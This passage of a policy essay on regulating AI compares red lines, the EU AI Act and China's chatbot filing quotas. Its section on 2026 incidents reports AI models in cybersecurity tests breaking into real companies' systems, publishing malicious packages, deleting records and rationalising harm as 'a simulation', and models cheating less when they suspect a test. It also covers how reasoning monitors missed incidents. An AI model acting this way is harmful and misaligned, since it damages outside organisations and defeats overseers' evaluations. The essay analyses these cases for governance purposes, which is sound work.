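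A good red line, in their view, is clear, meaning that the behaviour is well defined and measurable. The behaviour is also obviously unacceptable, so any breach is a severe harm by common standards. The rule is universal, applying equally across contexts, countries and periods. They add that compliance should be difficult, because a main purpose of red lines is to improve safety engineering, and a rule that developers could satisfy with a simple output filter would not do that.

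The article lists nine possible red lines, though its authors stress that listing one does not mean they want it in law. Besides Russell's three, they are physical attacks, impersonating a human, defamation, unauthorised surveillance, leaking private information and discrimination. The authors admit that several of these fail their own criteria. Whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows, and countries differ on what counts as defamation and on which groups discrimination law protects. But the ban on impersonating a human is easy enough to write that New York and California have enacted versions of it, which require notices telling users they are talking to AI.

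Campaigners have since tried to make red lines international. In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations. The list of candidates has also grown. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) reports support among participants for lines on large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety. These are serious harms, but there is no clear boundary between manipulation and advertising or ordinary persuasion, so a ban on manipulation would be about as hard to apply as New York's ban on flattering children.

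The ban on breaking into computers comes close to meeting all three criteria. The difficulty is in the word "unauthorised". Companies pay security experts to attack their systems, and AI developers test their models on similar exercises, so the same act can be a crime or legitimate work depending on who agreed to it. The long American dispute over "authorized access" was about people who had partial permission, so it doesn't apply to a company that has never heard of a test and has given no permission.

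### Real intrusions during tests, July to September 2026

Several real cases in the summer of 2026 involved this red line. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta and Google then confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

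The most detailed account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic examined its three incidents and a fourth found later. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic ships with released models.

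| Model | How its written reasoning described the surroundings | What it did | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence that the internet was real | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | A full replica of the internet, until it realised its mistake | Entered unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped | In most reruns it carried on |
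| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised this |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Clearer wording of the rule would not have prevented these incidents. The organisations were real, they had not authorised the intrusions, and any court could have applied a ban on breaking into computers to these facts. Part of the failure lay in the test set-up, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. But a model that stays within a red line only when isolation prevents it from crossing is not really obeying the rule. Anthropic also found fault with how the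 models weighed the evidence they had.

In the most telling experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it would see. Clearer signs of a real internet made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. Anthropic also showed single outputs from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. So the model had settled on the interpretation that let it continue at some point during the long run. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also identifies recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

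In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude wrote. A regulator who reads a model's reasoning to find out whether it meant to cross a red line would risk making the same mistake.

In a related incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately enabled internet access to give the models the tools that a real attacker would have. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. eWeek's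 *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 was the worst. An examiner who tested Mythos 5 by asking it about the rule could therefore have passed the model.

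Failure rates varied widely with the circumstances. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found its first three incidents, which spanned six runs, or roughly 1 run in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in about 1 run in 5. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's transcripts cover several models and many of those runs probably never had an open connection. Even so, a developer could have quoted the lower rate to a regulator in good faith.

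A simple ban that punishes breaches afterwards would require no prediction, but somebody still has to notice the breach. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. An outside enforcer would have depended on the developer's willingness to keep and search those records.

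### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic audited these models for dangerous behaviour before release, but the audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the exercise's scope. It has now added such a test, which covers the failure it knows about.

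Verification is harder still because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, warns that a system capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless during a test and behave differently once in use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

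AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. This is one test of one model, and considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. If a regulator counted only the runs in which the model never raised the possibility, then at that rate only 120 of 3,000 runs without dangerous behaviour would count. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on dangerous behaviour at 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 1,000. This is the pessimistic extreme, because some of the other 2,880 runs surely carry information, though nobody knows how much.

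To find out, testers have to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, but if the result holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating almost fivefold.

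Developers have published less than a regulator would need on how awareness of testing affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of testing shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

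A model that believes it is being tested may behave better or worse. In peralice's experiment, mentioning a benchmark reduced misconduct, while in the hacking incidents the idea that nothing was real seems to have served as an excuse for it. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a true simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was correct. It is hard to tell whether that 30 per cent overstates or understates the danger in real use, so testers cannot correct their results by a fixed factor. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. That seems the right policy for failures, but it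 does not help with tests that a model passes, where the doubt is greatest.

A licensing office would have the same trouble. It could invent a new test for each applicant, but unlike Volkswagen's software, a model that has learned what tests generally look like may recognise a new one. Supervised use would give the office better evidence, because the model would be handling real customers' requests rather than a test. However, the office could detect the most dangerous behaviours this way only by letting them happen.

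### "You need to show us"

Advocates of red lines reply that a developer should not release a system unless it can show that the system will stay within the lines. Russell thinks governments can reasonably tell developers, as quoted in China Daily, that "you need to show us that it's not going to do these things". On this view, the weakness of current tests is the developer's problem, and "nobody knows how to check" is no more acceptable than it would be from the builder of a nuclear power station. At a conference in Paris in February 2026, Russell asked his audience to imagine a world that was developing human-level AI, had put tests in place, and then saw its systems fail them and behave dangerously. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that he wanted such warnings to prompt policymakers to act.

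The argument is consistent, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Applied strictly, the requirement would therefore keep every current frontier model off the market, including for uses in which a break-in is barely possible. Some advocates would welcome that. The others have to accept something less than a guarantee, and somebody then has to decide how much assurance is enough.

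Russell and his co-authors call formal proof the gold standard for software. But frontier models are vastly larger than the small neural networks for aircraft for which exact answers exist, and a proof would also need a mathematical definition of "unauthorised". Where proof is not possible, the article asks for high-confidence guarantees like those in aviation and nuclear energy. Even aviation allows a failure rate above zero, so a red line written as absolute in the statute would become a numerical threshold in practice, and the evidence for any such number is currently poor.

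Checking a model at release may also be too late. Anthropic's four incidents happened in evaluations of the kind it runs before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who argues that a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal testing. For that stage, rules about the test environment look more useful than red lines, because an inspector can check whether a test network is isolated far more easily than whether a model would behave well on an open one. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced before resuming most of its work.

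After release, too, most of the evidence a developer can offer is about the deployment. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked its three main incidents, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as unreal. The same model might therefore keep to the red line in one product and cross it in another, depending on which safeguards the operator runs. The article by Russell and his co-authors allows for this by naming licensing and safety cases among the ways to show compliance. Even if legislators write a single rule for everybody, such as "no breaking into computer systems", an official who asks for proof of compliance will have to judge it one deployment at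 a time.

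## The EU AI Act: general requirements filled in by technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in spring 2024, bans a few practices. For most other dangerous uses, legislators wrote general requirements, left European standards bodies to work out the details, and allowed many makers to check their own products. The law covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. In the Act's terms, the maker is the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system is the "deployer". No company has yet had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, less than a week before they were due to apply.

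### A hiring tool, from classification to requirements

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and gives the employer a list of the five best candidates. A system is high-risk under the Act if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and border control. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies a nearly identical tool as high-risk. Even if recruiters can override the ranking, the scores are still a primary input to their decision.

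The official text in the European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system in the listed areas if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Programs that schedule interviews or arrange the contents of CVs in a database for recruiters to search are exempt, but a program that searches an agency's CVs against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist is high-risk. Adding a button that sorts search results by fit could make an exempt program high-risk.

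The provider makes this judgement about its own product. If it claims an exemption, it must document its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask for the documentation. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May.

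Once the tool counts as high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 apply. They require documentation, automatic logs and instructions for the employer, which are fairly easy to check. The other requirements are less specific.

| Requirement | General terms in the Act | What somebody must still decide for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" | How many good applicants the tool may wrongly reject |
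| Data (Article 10) | Suitable and representative data for training and testing | Whether ten years of one employer's past hires will do |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to oversee the system effectively | How many rankings a recruiter can check in an hour |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | An "appropriate" level throughout the system's life | What a correct ranking is, and how often the tool must produce one |

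The last of these is the phrase from the hypothetical pharmacy statute, and it is no easier to apply here. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for 100 places on a shortlist, 180 of the men and 160 of the women are well qualified, and the tool shortlists only qualified people. If it picks the same share of male and female applicants, it shortlists 60 men and 40 women. A qualified man then has a 33 per cent chance of making the list, and a qualified woman 25 per cent. If it instead gives every qualified applicant the same chance, about 29 per cent, it shortlists 53 men and 47 women. That is 11.8 per cent of the women who applied and 8.8 per cent of the men. The ratio of those rates is 0.75, and American guidelines of 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign of discrimination.

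Neither version shortlists anyone unsuitable, so improving the algorithm would not resolve which kind of fairness the tool should provide. The legislators did not make that choice, so someone else has to.

### Who checks the tool

The provider of the hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. Annex VI of the Act sets out the steps, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider checks that it has a proper quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and changing its products. It also checks that its technical documentation meets the requirements and that its design process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

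Other systems get a more independent check, according to the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 43*.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems outside biometrics, including hiring, credit and education | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
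| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | An outside body |
| AI in products already under EU safety law | Whoever assesses the product under that law |

The outside organisation is called a notified body, and the provider can choose which one to use. When police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the biometric system, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead. The assessor examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and monitors the quality system afterwards.

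The rule for biometrics sensibly requires independent assessment where there is no agreed standard to check against. No such rule applies to the hiring tool, whose provider assesses itself even when the only text to check against is the word "appropriate". The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have read the Act as a first step towards licensing, but its treatment of hiring software bears little resemblance to licensing. The Commission could bring it closer by extending outside assessment to the rest of Annex III, which it can do without a new statute. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether enough notified bodies are available.

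After sale, the provider must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This works like a change control plan, except that the provider of a hiring tool approves its own plan.

Even a notified body examines only the product and its provider, without visiting the employers who use it. One employer might read all 1,000 applications and use the ranking only to decide which to read first. Another might interview the top five and reject the other 995 unread. The second deployment is far riskier, but the provider assesses the product only once for both. To deal with the difference, the Act requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. It also requires public bodies, and private firms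 that provide public services, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the product. A public hospital would therefore have to consider its rejected applicants in advance, while a supermarket chain using the same tool would not.

### How a committee's document gains legal force

EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislation contains only "essential requirements", and European standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission formally asks one or more of three recognised private standards organisations to develop a European standard, which is then called a harmonised standard. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. The committee drafts a standard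 and puts it out for public comment, and the members of CEN and CENELEC normally vote on it. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard creates a presumption of conformity only from that point, meaning that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show by other means that its risks are acceptable and its accuracy appropriate, and few companies will want to argue that from scratch.

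The hard part of specifying safe AI is therefore left to JTC 21. Legislators could agree to require "acceptable" risk without agreeing on what is acceptable, but engineers cannot test for it until somebody supplies a measure and a threshold, or at least a method for choosing them. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, with tests that others can reproduce, but it should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements. It is hard to see how a committee could turn "acceptable risk" into a reproducible test without interpreting it. The committee could instead tell each provider to set and justify its own threshold, but that would return the decision to the company.

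The Commission supervises the work. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found, among other problems, that the level of detail was wrong. It also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, in place of a new European one, because "risk" meant different things in the two texts. But it cannot dictate a standard's technical content. If it dislikes the result, it can withhold the reference in the Official Journal or write "common specifications" instead, though in February 2026 it was not planning to write any.

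### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

In its first request, in 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard written to support the Act on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard was almost fifteen months late, and it took legal effect ten weeks after high-risk providers were originally supposed to comply.

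This standard, EN 18286, concerns quality management and covers governance, documentation and control of a system over its life, in the same terms for every sector. It helps the maker of a hiring tool to organise its work, but the maker still has no harmonised standard on acceptable risk or appropriate accuracy. For that company, the change is more modest than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in announcing that the standard "changes everything". The risk management standard was still a draft when CEN's members received it for comment in May 2026, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site on standards, counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The published ones include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, while those on risk management and trustworthiness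 are still in development.

To save time, the standards bodies can skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry goes well, under an exceptional measure from October 2025. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A flaw that somebody has already pointed out could therefore stay in the version that gives companies their presumption of conformity, unless the Commission catches it.

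Legislators responded to the delay by postponing the requirements through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Its recitals, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to delays in producing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The trade association Leaseurope reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products.

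By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. California's first chatbot statute took eleven months from introduction to effect. Much of the difference comes from the EU's far wider ambitions, but its legislators also chose to delay the general requirements rather than let them apply on time and leave courts and regulators to interpret them. They evidently thought it unfair to hold companies to requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. The law's timetable therefore came to depend on a private committee's progress. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant will have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

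The Omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and dropped the original Act's requirement that the Commission set a binding template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission instead has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. That leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it.

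### The bans in Article 5

The Act's prohibitions do not depend on technical standards, and the original ones have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5 forbids, among other things, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and using AI to recognise emotions in workplaces and schools. The Commission reads "workplace" to include recruitment, so if the maker of the hiring tool added a feature that scored nervousness from applicants' faces in video interviews, good documentation would not make it legal.

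These are prescriptive rules. The clearest are as easy to apply as the ban on breaking into computers, but others are looser. Scoring people on their social behaviour, for example, is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. A court will have to decide what is disproportionate, as it would under an open-ended standard.

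The Omnibus added two bans, on AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. An app built to undress people in photographs is plainly illegal. Selling a general image generator is illegal if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get these images from it without significant technical modification, and if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this. So even though almost everybody supports the bans, applying them to the most widely used products requires an assessment of the provider's safeguards.

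Article 5 contains a small permit system. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a victim or preventing an imminent attack. For those, a judge or an independent authority must normally review the circumstances and approve the use beforehand. Legislators settled on this system because they could not agree on a complete ban or on general permission.

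### Private committees and public values

In *The European Union's AI Act*, the legal scholars Smuha and Yeung argue that this design leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers without adequate oversight. They accept that most of the requirements will help make software perform consistently and as its maker claims. But a hiring tool can perform consistently and still be unfair. Protection against unfairness depends on Article 9, under which the provider identifies the risks and decides which are acceptable, though the people who bear those risks may judge them very differently. Engineers are familiar with risks to health, but Smuha and Yeung doubt that a software firm can measure a "risk to fundamental rights" in the same way.

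Smuha and Yeung also point to an ambiguity in Article 9, which requires providers to consider only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information. On one reading, providers could ignore any risk that they cannot reduce. For example, if every large employer in a town buys the same hiring tool, an applicant whom it ranks badly may be unable to find work nearby, and no single maker can design that risk away. Smuha and Yeung note that the Act's stated aims support the opposite reading, on which a product cannot be sold if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce.

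The choice between the two shortlists, one with 60 men and 40 women and the other with 53 men and 47 women, is political as well as technical, and JTC 21 works largely out of public view. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the standards work and that outsiders cannot find out whom the experts represent. The Commission replied that, according to a survey within JTC 21, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot check this, because the membership list does not show employers. An "independent" may also be a consultant, and the group had asked that consultants name their clients. Trade unions and consumer groups have seats but few resources. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives on average 366,000 euros a year from the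 EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

The Commission defends the companies' role by saying that the work needs industrial expertise. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude anyone who makes AI systems. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. National governments and the European Parliament can also object formally to a harmonised standard. These safeguards should catch a standard that plainly falls short of the Act, but they are less likely to catch a debatable choice between two reasonable measures of fairness, which only specialists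 may notice.

Critics also object to the Act's fixed categories. Smuha and Yeung repeat a long-standing objection that any list of high-risk uses will include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Letting providers exempt themselves helps with the harmless ones, but it sacrifices some of the certainty the list was meant to provide. The Commission can add uses within the list's eight areas, but only legislators can add a new area. The rules for general-purpose models have a similar problem. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Smuha and Yeung call this threshold rather arbitrary because smaller models can be dangerous too, although the Commission can designate those individually.

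### One law for every context, or one for each

Supporters of the Act can answer that the alternative was 27 national laws. A company with one hiring tool would have faced 27 definitions of high risk and perhaps 27 tests of accuracy, which would have favoured large firms with large legal departments. Standards can also adapt to technical change, because a committee can replace an outdated test without amending the statute. The slow progress on the first standards makes this advantage look smaller than it did in 2021, but revising a finished standard should be quicker than writing the first one.

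The Act provides regulatory sandboxes for products that fit no existing test. A provider and a national authority agree on a plan, and the provider develops and tests its system for a limited time under the authority's supervision, sometimes on real users. A sandbox is the closest an ordinary company comes to a case-by-case review under the Act. The maker of the hiring tool could use one to find out how recruiters behave when the ranking is wrong, which no document review would reveal. Sandboxes are voluntary, so the companies that most need supervision can choose not to join. The Omnibus gave governments until August 2027 to open sandboxes.

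A deeper objection is that hiring, border control and electricity supply have too little in common for one set of requirements. Smuha and Yeung complain that the Act treats AI systems like toys or measuring instruments, which a maker can test in isolation, even though the effects of AI systems depend on the institutions that use them. On this view, employment regulators should write the requirements for hiring tools and bank supervisors those for credit scoring, since they already know what goes wrong there. "Appropriate accuracy" would then have a definite meaning in each field. The Omnibus moves slightly in this direction for physical products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that parts of the Act need not apply there.

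Separate laws would work less well for AI systems that have no fixed context. A manager can paste forty CVs into a general-purpose assistant and ask for the best five. No employment regulator would have examined the assistant, because nobody sold it as a hiring tool. The AI Act deals with this harshly, since an organisation that turns a general system to a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original maker must then help with documentation and testing, unless it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. An AI company can therefore avoid this obligation with a sentence in its terms of use, leaving the employer to assess a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

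## China: each chatbot registered against numerical tests of its answers

Since February 2024 an official Chinese document has specified how often a generative AI service may give an unacceptable answer and how many answers its provider must test. The EU's AI Act has no such figures. A service in China also needs a government filing number before the public may use it, and officials can ask for more than the tests require. The Chinese system therefore combines a prescriptive rule with something close to a licence.

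### How a service gets a filing number

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI in July 2023. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. A company that uses such a system only internally is exempt. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", Article 17 requires its provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures do not define that phrase. In practice it covers every AI service open to the public, including foreign ones (Pi, Li and Singh, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, 2026).

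A company that wants to launch a general chatbot built on its own model first tests the model's answers and training data, or hires an outside assessor to do so, and writes a report. The 2024 rules required the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for security and legal affairs to sign any report on an in-house assessment. The company then applies through the Cyberspace Administration's local office and submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Pi and colleagues describe repeated consultations and tests at this stage. A successful applicant receives a filing number, and the Cyberspace Administration adds the service's name to a public list but does not publish the technical documents. Some app stores refuse to list an app without a filing number.

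An app that only calls a model already on the list can use a shorter process, registration, in which a local office mostly records the details. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

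The best available figure for the waiting time comes from Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months by guiding applicants individually. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) adds that the city had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China. Applicants in places with less experienced officials may wait longer.

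A filing can be specific to a product and its stated use. Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for a voice assistant built on a Douyin model for one of its electric cars after several national authorities reviewed the assistant, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

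### The quotas

The figures first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee released on 29 February 2024. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated both under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024 and 2026). State institutes and universities drafted the 2025 standard with companies that have to meet it, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The prefix GB/T marks it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues find that it works as the benchmark for filing.

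Both texts list the same 31 risks, in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
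| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to physical or mental health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failure in demanding uses | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company writes its own test questions and should update them at least monthly. It then has to pass four kinds of test.

| What the company tests | Questions it must write | Sample, at least | Pass mark |
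|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90 per cent free of all 31 risks, in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items checked by people and 10 per cent of all data by software | 96 per cent clean by hand, 98 per cent by software |

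A chatbot may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions that it ought to answer. Without this limit, a useless chatbot that declined every question could pass, because it would never say anything unsafe.

### What a pass permits

A model can give 100 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. This threshold is less lax than it sounds, because the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the standard counts the model's raw output, before any filter. If the finished service filtered out nine in ten unsafe answers, users would see only ten of those 100.

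A worse weakness is that the pass mark applies to the total score. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on endangering somebody's physical or mental health, the risk closest to the harm that led to the American chatbot laws. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and a model could answer all ten dangerously and still score 99 per cent. The refusal test might not catch this, because its questions have to cover only the first two groups of risks.

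If all 1,000 test answers are clean, the model's true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. For a service that gives ten million answers a day, that would allow 30,000 unsafe answers a day if users' questions were as provocative as the test questions. Most users ask about homework and recipes, so it might be fairer to assume that one question in a thousand resembles the test. The service would then receive 10,000 such questions a day, and the upper bound would fall to 30 unsafe answers. Under the same assumption, a model that had only just passed, with 100 failures in its sample, would give about 1,000 unsafe answers a day.

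These figures account for neither the filter nor the unsafe answers that ordinary questions occasionally produce. To show that at most ten of its ten million daily answers were unsafe, a company would need to test about three million answers to questions like those its users ask and find none unsafe. The quotas are useful for finding a model with hardly any safeguards, but a pass is weak evidence about rare failures in a service of this size.

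Somebody also has to decide which answers are unsafe, and "harming the national image" is as open-ended as "reasonable care", even when a regulator attaches a percentage to it. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three legal experts independently judged models' answers to 249 questions. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two competent assessors could therefore put a borderline model on opposite sides of the 90 per cent threshold.

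### What officials add to the numbers

A company that meets every quota has no clear right to a filing number. In practice, filing works as approval before launch, but the Interim Measures do not call it a permit or say when officials may refuse it. A separate article covers services that need an administrative permit under other laws. Pi and colleagues note that the repeated consultations with local officials have no explicit legal basis. An applicant who has passed all the tests has little in the Measures to cite against a further request.

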